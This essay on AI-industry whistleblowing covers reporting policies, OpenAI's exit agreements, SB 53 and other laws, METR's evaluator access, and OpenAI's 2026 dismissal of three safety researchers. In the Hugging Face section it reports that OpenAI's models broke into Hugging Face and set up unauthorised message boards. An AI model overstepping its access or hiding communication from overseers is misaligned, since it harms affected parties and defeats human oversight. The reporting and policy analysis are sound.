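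The campaign's best argument for publishing internal reporting policies is that some employees are afraid to ask about them. In AIWI's interviews, many current and former insiders did not know about or understand their company's channel. One former insider said that managers automatically learned when somebody took the training on internal reporting. A public policy lets a nervous employee, or someone considering a job offer, read the rules without alerting anyone. It also lets lawyers and researchers find faults in the policy before an employee has to rely on it.

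AIWI argues that companies lose little by publishing these policies because they contain no trade secrets. Its founder told Transformer, for the article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that one AI company had answered its campaign for publication with a cease-and-desist letter, but he declined to name the company. Neither Meta nor Alphabet responded when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

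Publishing whistleblowing statistics is common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published them. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as companies that publish annual figures, though it did not score Microsoft's policy. Microsoft's example weakens any argument that a large technology company can't publish such figures, but totals covering every kind of workplace complaint would reveal little about AI safety.

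If a company published that it had received only one AI safety report that year and rejected it, colleagues might guess who had sent it. To reduce this risk, the company could publish combined figures for several years and give the board a full breakdown. Readers would also need to know how long cases took and what changed as a result, because a low number of reports might mean either few problems or little trust.

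Companies can also show whether a channel works by publishing details of incidents. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI was developing a framework in September 2026 for reporting cases of misalignment found during training, testing and use. For each incident, the company could disclose whether an employee had raised the problem beforehand and how long the company took to act. If employees had warned about several incidents and the company had acted on none of the warnings, readers would learn more about the channel from those disclosures than from the company's policy.

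## Legal and contractual protection against retaliation

A company can promise not to punish employees for raising concerns and still write contracts that make speaking up very expensive. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they later criticised the company. California and Illinois have since passed laws that limit such contracts, but employees' protection still depends on their jobs, where they work and whom they tell.

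### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes theirs) after they have worked for a set time. On 17 May 2024 Vox reported that the company had departing employees sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. According to the passage Willison (2024) quotes, merely acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars. A forum post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, traced the practice back to at least 2017 and added that signers became personally liable, without limit, for financial or reputational harm they later caused the company.

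Suppose a former OpenAI engineer had $2 million in vested equity and thought there was a 5% chance that the company would take it if she spoke out (both figures are invented). The expected cost of speaking out would be $100,000, before legal fees. A rule against unfair dismissal would not help her, because she had already left.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. In the post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Even if both statements were true, the threat could still have pressured people to sign, since they had no way to know that OpenAI would never carry it out.

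Vox then obtained some of the documents. Its follow-up, in a passage reposted by mhlakhani (2024), quotes a letter signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, that gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their vested units. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* treats Altman's signature on other documents as a sign that he did know. The signature alone doesn't prove that, because chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, but staff still had a leader who had either approved the threat or failed to notice it.

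On 23 May OpenAI told current and former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and never would, as NBC Los Angeles (2024) reported. In a statement to CNBC, quoted by Quartz, it promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing clauses, except where the obligation was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released "a majority" of past employees.

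The exception could matter a good deal, because mutual clauses are probably most common when people negotiate their exits individually, and senior people with the most knowledge are the most likely to negotiate. Another forum post, *OpenAI Fallout*, pointed out that people who were still bound could not reveal it, so a lack of complaints did not show that OpenAI had released everyone.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some exit agreements, though there is no sign that it threatened to take away vested equity. In July 2024 it told former staff that they could disclose these clauses and that it would not enforce them against anyone raising a safety concern. Its October 2024 scaling policy included a similar promise.

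### The four demands of the "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories argued that employees were among the few people able to hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. They asked every frontier AI company to make four commitments.

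| Demand | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that ban criticism over risks, and no loss of vested benefits for such criticism | Largely met at OpenAI and Anthropic, apart from OpenAI's exception for mutual clauses |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met, since California requires an anonymous internal channel but no link to an independent body |
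| Freedom to raise risks in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected | Depends on company policy, because the state AI laws don't cover public statements |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | Not met in the United States, while EU law offers something similar for breaches of law |

The fourth demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other routes had failed. The signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first. A company with a poor process therefore has a weaker case for demanding silence.

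The following month, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan cited the letter and the exit agreements when they wrote to Altman (Warren and Trahan, 2024).

### Danger that breaks no law

Whistleblower laws commonly protect people who report lawbreaking. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, for example, bars retaliation against employees who report a violation of law to a government agency or inside their company. But few laws limit how dangerous an AI model may be. A company could discover that its model might help someone make a biological weapon, describe the risk honestly and release the model anyway, possibly without breaking any law. If so, an employee who warned the government would not be reporting a violation of law.

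In early 2025, a group of experts advising California's governor appeared to suggest protecting employees who warn about risky but lawful conduct only if it violated company policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, since each new promise would give staff another protected ground for complaint. They preferred to protect employees who reasonably believe there is a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, a test found in several existing laws, including the one for federal government workers. The group's final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), named whistleblower protection as a key way to learn more than companies choose to disclose.

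### What California's SB 53 protects

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), protects a "covered employee", defined as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in injury. A researcher who tests models for biological risks clearly qualifies, but an engineer who works on billing software and sees a worrying result probably doesn't.

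The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information shows one of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety as a result of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated SB 53's rules on transparency and safety.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition would not cover a chatbot that harmed 1,000 people, one at a time, by giving them dangerous medical advice.

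Reporting a violation is often easier than showing a danger on this scale. SB 53 requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to follow their own published safety frameworks. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If a company skips a test that its framework requires, an employee can report the omission without estimating how many people might die. Bullock and Arnold's objection still partly applies, because employees have fewer violations to report when their company's framework is vague.

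SB 53 protects a covered employee who takes her information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not protect her if she tells a journalist or an outside evaluator. Nor does it list California's Office of Emergency Services as a protected recipient, even though that agency collects reports of critical safety incidents from companies and the public.

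Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the reporter every month on the investigation and any action taken, so the channel must let the company reply without learning the reporter's identity. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors. This requirement is stronger than OpenAI's published policy, which lets its Compliance team decide whether a safety concern reaches the board. If a report accuses a director, the company doesn't have to share it with that director, though the law doesn't expressly forbid sharing it.

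Employees can use the reporting channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. A researcher who reports one odd result that nobody has reproduced might therefore be entitled to monthly updates on her report but have weak protection if the company identified her.

### Proving retaliation

Companies rarely admit to retaliation, so the outcome of a case often depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a researcher reports a danger to the attorney general and her employer dismisses her three weeks later for mishandling documents. Under SB 53, she has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, though not necessarily the main one. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed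 her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

An employee who sues over retaliation can ask the court for a temporary order before the case ends, and the judge must consider whether the company's action would frighten other employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. These rules mostly reduce the harm retaliation does to the employee, although companies that expect to lose in court may also retaliate less often.

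Employees must know about these rights to use them. SB 53 requires developers either to display a notice at work or to send covered employees a written one every year. Luskin (2025) welcomed this part of the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, despite her overall criticism. From January 2027 the attorney general must also produce an annual summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed, which should give the first official indication of whether employees use the law.

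### Illinois and New York

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of California's employee provisions. It also protects disclosures to the state's emergency management agency. California's SB 53 already requires the anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents all three as an advance on California.

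The Illinois act is weaker in some ways. It leaves out California's rules on the burden of proof, temporary court orders and legal fees, and it doesn't give individuals a right to sue over violations. The duty to follow a published safety framework doesn't begin until 2028, so for the first year employees won't be able to report a breach of the framework as a violation.

Illinois employees can rely instead on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amends to cover violations of the new AI law. The act also protects employees who warn a government agency, a supervisor or a board member about a lawful practice that they believe in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. They don't have to work on safety or show that 50 people might be hurt.

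New York has a similar arrangement, but its AI law does not contribute to it. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no section on whistleblowers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts protected whistleblowers.

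Section 740 of New York's Labor Law still protects employees in the state. According to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* (2022), it also covers former employees and individual independent contractors. It protects people who report lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and people who refuse to take part in such activity. Before going to a public body, employees must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer time to respond. They can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe their supervisor already knows and won't act.

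Lawmakers could easily remove this protection. *An Act to amend the labor law and the civil service law* (2025), a bill introduced in the New York State Assembly in April 2025, would let employees take their concerns to the public, but only about violations of law. It would delete the wording that protects warnings about lawful dangers, a protection that AI safety researchers may need most.

### The European rules

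The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects a wide range of people, including contractors, job applicants, former employees and suppliers' staff. Once a whistleblower shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for justified reasons. She cannot sign these rights away in a contract. Under the AI Act, the directive has applied to reports of breaches of the Act since 2 August 2026. Employees enforce their rights through national laws, which differ in detail.

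The directive also protects an employee who goes public if she has reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public. This comes close to the fourth demand of the "Right to Warn" letter, but the employee must be reporting a breach of EU law, not just a danger. The AI Act narrows this gap by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee could often argue that a reckless release breaches that duty.

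In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions through a secure inbox. An engineer in San Francisco could send the office valuable evidence, but European law might not protect her from being fired.

### The federal bill

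A federal law could give staff the same protection in every state. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. The bill would cover reports of violations of federal law, failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, and security weaknesses that could let someone steal the technology. According to *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by the senator's office, it would protect current and former employees.

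The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) is not law. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* listed no action since the Senate sent the bill to committee on the day it was introduced. Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support and cites restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the bill.

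### Three people with the same warning

Suppose a company is about to release a model whose safeguards against biological weapons fail in very long conversations. The company's framework allows the release, and its public statements are accurate. A safety researcher, a contractor and a former employee all know about the flaw and want to warn the authorities.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's Section 740 | EU directive |
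|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Contractor | Not mentioned | Covered if an individual contractor | Covered |
| Former employee | Not mentioned | Covered | Covered |
| Danger that breaks no law | Covered if catastrophic | Covered if substantial and specific | Not covered |
| Telling the press | Not covered | Not covered | Covered in limited circumstances |

The researcher is in the strongest position in California. Her job is to assess this kind of risk, and her test records should give her reasonable cause to believe the danger is real. She can go to the attorney general without telling her manager first. If she posts her results online instead, she loses the protection of SB 53.

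The contractor rates the model's answers and works for an outside firm. SB 53 doesn't mention contractors, and a court might also doubt that rating answers makes her responsible for managing risk. If the AI company asked her firm to take her off the project, she would have no clear remedy under that law. New York's protection for individual contractors might not help either, because another firm employs her. This gap is serious because contractors sometimes see what employees miss. Contractors on Anthropic's rating platforms, for example, were well placed to notice that its biological weapons filters were off.

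Former employees no longer have a job to lose, but the company could sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement or give them a bad reference. SB 53 does not mention former employees, even though California passed it the year after OpenAI's exit agreements became a scandal. Its ban on contracts that prevent protected reports may help those who signed while they were still covered employees, but only if a court reads it that way. New York's law covers former employees more clearly, and it also bars threats to their current or future work.

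### The employers' case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. Sharing a risk report widely among staff can lead to leaks to rivals and less frank writing, and these risks are greater if an employee publishes the report. An employee who sees one alarming test may not know that another team has already fixed the problem, and the company may be unable to correct her without revealing more confidential information.

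Most of these arguments are about public disclosure, whereas the American laws mainly protect reports to the authorities or within the company. California exempts SB 53 reports from its public records law, and state officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing on a report. Bullock and Arnold add that a secure government hotline would benefit companies too, by making leaks to competitors less likely. Federal trade secret law already gives people immunity for disclosing a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report suspected lawbreaking, but not for doing so to report a danger that is lawful.

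Protecting confidential information is also a weak justification for non-disparagement clauses. A former employee who thinks that OpenAI's leaders care too little about safety can say so without revealing any secrets. OpenAI made people keep the agreement itself secret, which protected its reputation and made it harder for prospective employees to learn what they might later have to sign.

Not all AI companies oppose legislation in this area. Anthropic supported SB 53, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. All three were responding to the whole bill, so their positions are weak evidence of their views on its whistleblower rules.

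Confidential reporting achieves little if the authority receiving a warning doesn't understand it or won't act. Katyal (2026, first published 2019) argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that whistleblower protection can counter corporate secrecy when governments are reluctant to regulate. She cites Christopher Wylie, who risked liability under his nondisclosure agreements to reveal that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. His disclosures led to federal inquiries.

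An employee can usually warn that a safeguard fails without explaining how to defeat it. This matters because, as an employer could fairly argue, the details of a biological weapons safeguard are more dangerous than a story about Facebook data. A law could protect an employee who publishes such a warning as a last resort and still let the company keep secret how the safeguard can be defeated.

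## Employees' contact with outside evaluators, and the OpenAI dismissals of 2026

California's SB 53 does not protect an employee who takes a warning to an outside evaluator, yet AI companies increasingly ask staff to talk to evaluators as part of their jobs. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including its technical contact for the evaluator METR. He says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information.

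### Why evaluators need help from staff

Evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Even with generous access, an evaluator faces far more company records than they can read and doesn't know which ones matter.

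METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its review of the Hugging Face break-in, gives some idea of how staff can help. METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself, so it had to ask for data. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records of AI agents at work, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a broader search and supplied 1,196 records, some of which METR already had.

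METR also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They explained how the company had put the datasets together, and one helped METR check that it had not missed important messages among nearly 19 million other entries. Some described things outside the agreed review. Several said that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, well before the dates METR was examining. Another suggested that training the agents to work together might explain some of their behaviour. METR could not pursue that idea under the terms of its review, but it knew to ask about it in a future one.

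Staff can also point out where a company's documents differ from its practice. For example, an engineer who ran one of Anthropic's contractor platforms might have told an evaluator that the platform's biological weapons filters were off.

Much of this knowledge is lost when the person who has it leaves. One commenter on the forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* recalled that Anthropic and METR kept changing their points of contact during an early collaboration because both were growing fast. If a company removes an evaluator's main contact, the evaluator may lose the person who knew where to look, even if it keeps all its formal access rights.

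Deeper access seems to improve the results. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR published, but they had no editorial control over its report. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says the depth of access let METR put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR wrote the progress report for its supporters, who presumably hoped the project had worked. METR also argued that periodic reviews of a whole company are more promising than reviews of one model at release, which makes sense when staff use powerful models that nobody outside can test.

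### What "employee-like access" means

In the forum discussion of early evaluations, a commenter proposed that if at least 10 people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. This would have given an evaluator similar access to models as staff, but employees also read internal documents, follow discussions and ask colleagues what went wrong.

Anthropic has gone much further. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR employees would work in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian) gives the terms in more detail. They differ considerably from those of METR's earlier work at OpenAI.

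| | METR at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Three researchers, for six days | Six METR employees |
| Data | Datasets that OpenAI supplied on request | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have |
| Contact with staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Encouragement to share as staff would with colleagues who work on alignment |
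| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture |
| What METR may say about redactions | Whether important information is missing | Whether it thinks a redaction is justified |

Anthropic can't veto METR's publications under the October terms. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. The comparison slightly overstates METR's independence, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, while METR is there by invitation. METR acknowledged this sort of pressure in its review at OpenAI. It depends on good relations with companies, and it wrote that the fear of discouraging them from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. METR took no payment for the review but used about $400,000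 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

The access has also produced less public evidence than the October terms might suggest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November under a broader rule that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted material.

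Outsiders therefore have to take much on trust, especially since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's employees are among the few people who could recognise a misreading, so it matters whether they feel free to tell METR about one. Access alone also doesn't make an evaluator competent. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

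An access agreement that gives evaluators the right to question employees also needs to give employees permission to answer. Anthropic's encouragement to employees to share with evaluators as they would with colleagues is a good start, but it leaves open what would happen to an employee who the company thought had shared too much.

### Interviewing everyone

Evaluators who want employees to offer criticism as well as explanations have to protect those who criticise. METR asked to speak with OpenAI's researchers because they were investigating the break-in, so OpenAI could probably have worked out who had told METR what. That would hardly matter to a researcher explaining how the company built a dataset, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to report that her manager had skipped a test.

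One solution is to interview everyone on a team, with the same questions and for the same length of time. Suppose six members of a 30-person team know about the skipped test. If the evaluator meets only the engineer who asked to talk and then reports the problem, her manager can easily guess who disclosed it. If the evaluator meets all 30, the manager can only narrow the list to the six who knew.

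Interviewing everyone also makes the evaluator more likely to hear about the test. If it picked three team members at random, it would have only about a 50% chance of meeting at least one of the six. Thirty 45-minute interviews would take less than 23 hours, which is not much for a review of a decision that could affect millions of people.

As with anonymous reports, the protection is weak when few people knew about the problem. If only two people knew that the team had skipped the test, the manager would see each as 50% likely to be the source, however many colleagues the evaluator had met. The evaluator could then treat the disclosure as a lead, find a document that confirms it and cite only the document. To hide the lead, the evaluator should ask for all the team's test records from the past three months, because a request for one file would show that somebody had pointed to it.

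Confirming what employees say also improves accuracy, because people repeat rumours and hold grudges. Five employees who give the same account may all have heard it from one person, so the evaluator should ask each of them how they know.

These precautions can fail if an evaluator takes notes on a company laptop or books interviews through the company's calendar, because the company may be able to read those records. Employees have good reason to ask where the notes will go, given the report that OpenAI used ChatGPT to look for leakers. A company that wants candid interviews could agree in advance never to request the notes or try to identify who said what.

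### From the Hugging Face review to the dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI took at least a week from the first signs of trouble to realise that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. METR called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of such incidents, and OpenAI announced that METR would assess how its models had behaved.

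Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR arrived on 29 July with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They had planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice to answer questions and fill gaps in the data. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's investigation.

In its report, published on 26 August, METR praised the openness of OpenAI's staff and called the exercise an "excellent precedent". METR did not assess OpenAI's handling of the break-in, because the agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem.

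On 12 September Sam Altman called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a "great idea", according to Koch and his co-authors. Around the end of the month Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments was that companies would partner with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that courts would not enforce it.

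Koch and his co-authors campaign on behalf of AI whistleblowers, and in their opinion piece they argue that companies can't police themselves. They stress that OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and their colleague Jasmine Wang two days after Brockman signed. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of a motive because an investigation that led to the dismissals may well have begun before the signing.

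The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

On 8 October Korbak and his two colleagues published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking to the press and wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring evaluators inside the company, to preserve its ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

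OpenAI replied the next day. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also sent staff a memo, so employees may know more about its reasons than the public does.

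### Where the accounts conflict

The researchers have each described the reason OpenAI gave them. The table draws on their letter and on the posts quoted in Forlini and Koch's article.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
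| Mikita Balesni | "Speaking too much to third party safety organizations" | Board members and executives knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Jasmine Wang | She accessed an executive's email | The company gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported opening a sensitive email within minutes |

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three researchers and gave their handling of information as the reason. The researchers accept that some of the material was sensitive but deny that they broke the rules in force at the time.

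The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. OpenAI could have dismissed Korbak for the information he sent METR without objecting to his speaking to METR at all. He would then be right that he was dismissed over his communication with METR, and the company would be right that it had not punished him for raising a safety concern. The dispute would be about whether he had permission to share particular information. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter describes internal policies for an unprecedented investigation "being developed in real time". Dated copies of those policies would probably settle much of the dispute.

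Wang's case differs because the reason she reports for her dismissal has nothing to do with outside evaluators. She warned colleagues that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with safety groups "could be next". Her account of the email does little to support that warning, though Korbak's and Balesni's accounts support it more. OpenAI made the cases harder to tell apart by announcing them together and telling Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three.

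In its October statements, OpenAI did not say what the information was, who had received it, or which rule each researcher had broken. It also did not disclose whether anyone independent had reviewed the decisions, or whether other employees had done similar things and kept their jobs. The researchers wrote that colleagues were also passing around an allegation about a shared board-level memo. Nobody had raised it with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

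A similar dispute in 2024 concerned rules on sharing information. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported the dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner and others. In Aschenbrenner's account, summarised in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he had shared a memo about poor security with the board after a serious incident. He said the document OpenAI accused him of leaking contained nothing confidential, and that the company told him it would not have dismissed him if not for the memo. OpenAI had not responded to his account more than a week later.

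In both disputes, employees deciding how openly to speak had only a brief official statement and the dismissed person's account to compare. Two cases don't establish a pattern, since any large company with valuable secrets will sometimes dismiss people for leaking.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and Goodfire (which studies their inner workings). The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, but it had not done so. They had also feared narrower access, and that fear may have been better founded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. He thought they plausibly met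 the weaker commitment in the White House accord.

### Telling enforcement from retaliation

A company has to be able to dismiss someone who gives away secrets, but almost everything an evaluator needs to see is sensitive. If the rule merely forbids "mishandling" such information, most employees who work with evaluators will eventually do something that a manager could call a breach. The company could then overlook the other breaches and dismiss only the employee who criticised a release, which would be retaliation even though she had broken the rule. Colleagues therefore need to know whether the company would have dismissed someone who had done the same thing but never criticised anybody. A court would ask a similar question under California's law.

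Specific rules on sharing would make this easier to answer. Before each review, the company could list what staff may tell the evaluator freely, what needs approval and what must stay inside. Staff might be free to share test results, for example, but not a customer's data. A named person would have to answer approval requests within a working day, and nobody could be punished for relying on the answer. In an emergency like the Hugging Face investigation, the company might have to change the list every few days. It should keep a dated copy of each version and judge employees by the one in force when they shared the information.

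The company should also decide in advance how it treats honest mistakes. If an employee opens the wrong email and reports it within minutes, dismissing her teaches other employees to keep quiet about their mistakes. An employee who hides a breach, or repeats it after a warning, deserves much less leniency.

An employee facing dismissal should get written reasons and a chance to reply before the decision. The reasons should state which rule the employee allegedly broke and when, and what information they allegedly shared and with whom. Korbak says that OpenAI told him its reason only verbally. Until it decides, a company can protect its systems from a suspected leaker by suspending the person's access on full pay.

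Somebody outside the employee's chain of command should then review the case. At OpenAI, the board's safety committee could appoint an outside lawyer to read the messages and interview the managers. The reviewer should also ask the evaluator what it received, because METR, for example, has its own record of what OpenAI's staff sent it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a protected channel for assessors to report interference and penalties for companies that retaliate. An evaluator could use this channel if its main contact disappeared halfway through a review.

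| What the reviewer checks | Suggests enforcement | Suggests retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Specific and in force at the time | Vague, or reinterpreted afterwards |
| Permission | The employee never asked, or ignored a refusal | A manager knew and approved |
| The evaluator's record | It received something on the prohibited list | It received only what the company had agreed to share |
| Similar cases | Colleagues who had criticised nobody got the same penalty | The company excused them |
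| Timing | The company acted soon after discovering the breach | It knew for months and acted after a criticism |

No single row is conclusive. A company may treat a critic more harshly because her breach did more damage, and a manager may have approved something he had no authority to approve. But four or five answers in the same column would be hard to explain in these ways.

Remaining staff also need an explanation, though a company may reasonably worry about privacy, lawsuits and repeating the secret it is trying to protect. It could still say, for example, that it dismissed someone for sending customer data to an outside group after being refused permission, and that staff may continue to discuss test results with METR. If that would reveal too much, the reviewer could tell employees whether the evidence supported the dismissal and whether the rules on talking to evaluators had changed.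 Privacy is a weaker reason for silence once the people concerned have published their own accounts and asked for clear rules.

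## Open letters, resignations and unions

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 published their letter after losing their jobs. Current employees can put more pressure on a company because it needs their work. They can threaten to leave, refuse certain tasks or take a dispute to the press, and a company finds this harder to ignore when many employees act together.

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) put the value of its contract at $9 million. If replacing an engineer cost Google $500,000 in recruitment and delays (an invented figure), losing 18 engineers would have cost as much as the contract brought in. But internal emails showed that executives expected the work to grow to more than $250 million, which would have taken more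 than 500 departures to match. Bad publicity can also put off customers and recruits, but that cost is harder to estimate.

If executives believe that employees will resign, they may give in before anyone leaves. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey that asked AI researchers what they would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Of the 524 who took part, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Only 17% of the researchers invited responded, and people are much more likely to say they would resign than to do it. At Google, at least 13 people left over Maven, roughly one for every 300 to 500 who signed the petition against it. Maven was not an autonomous weapon, though, so some signers who stayed might have resigned over one.

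| Campaign | Main demand | Who took part | Company's response | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven petition, 2018 | Cancel the contract and adopt a policy against building warfare technology | More than 4,000 Google employees | Did not renew the contract and published AI principles | Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 |
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | Reinstate Sam Altman and replace the board | More than 700 of about 770 employees | Altman returned within five days | Most of the directors who dismissed him left the board |
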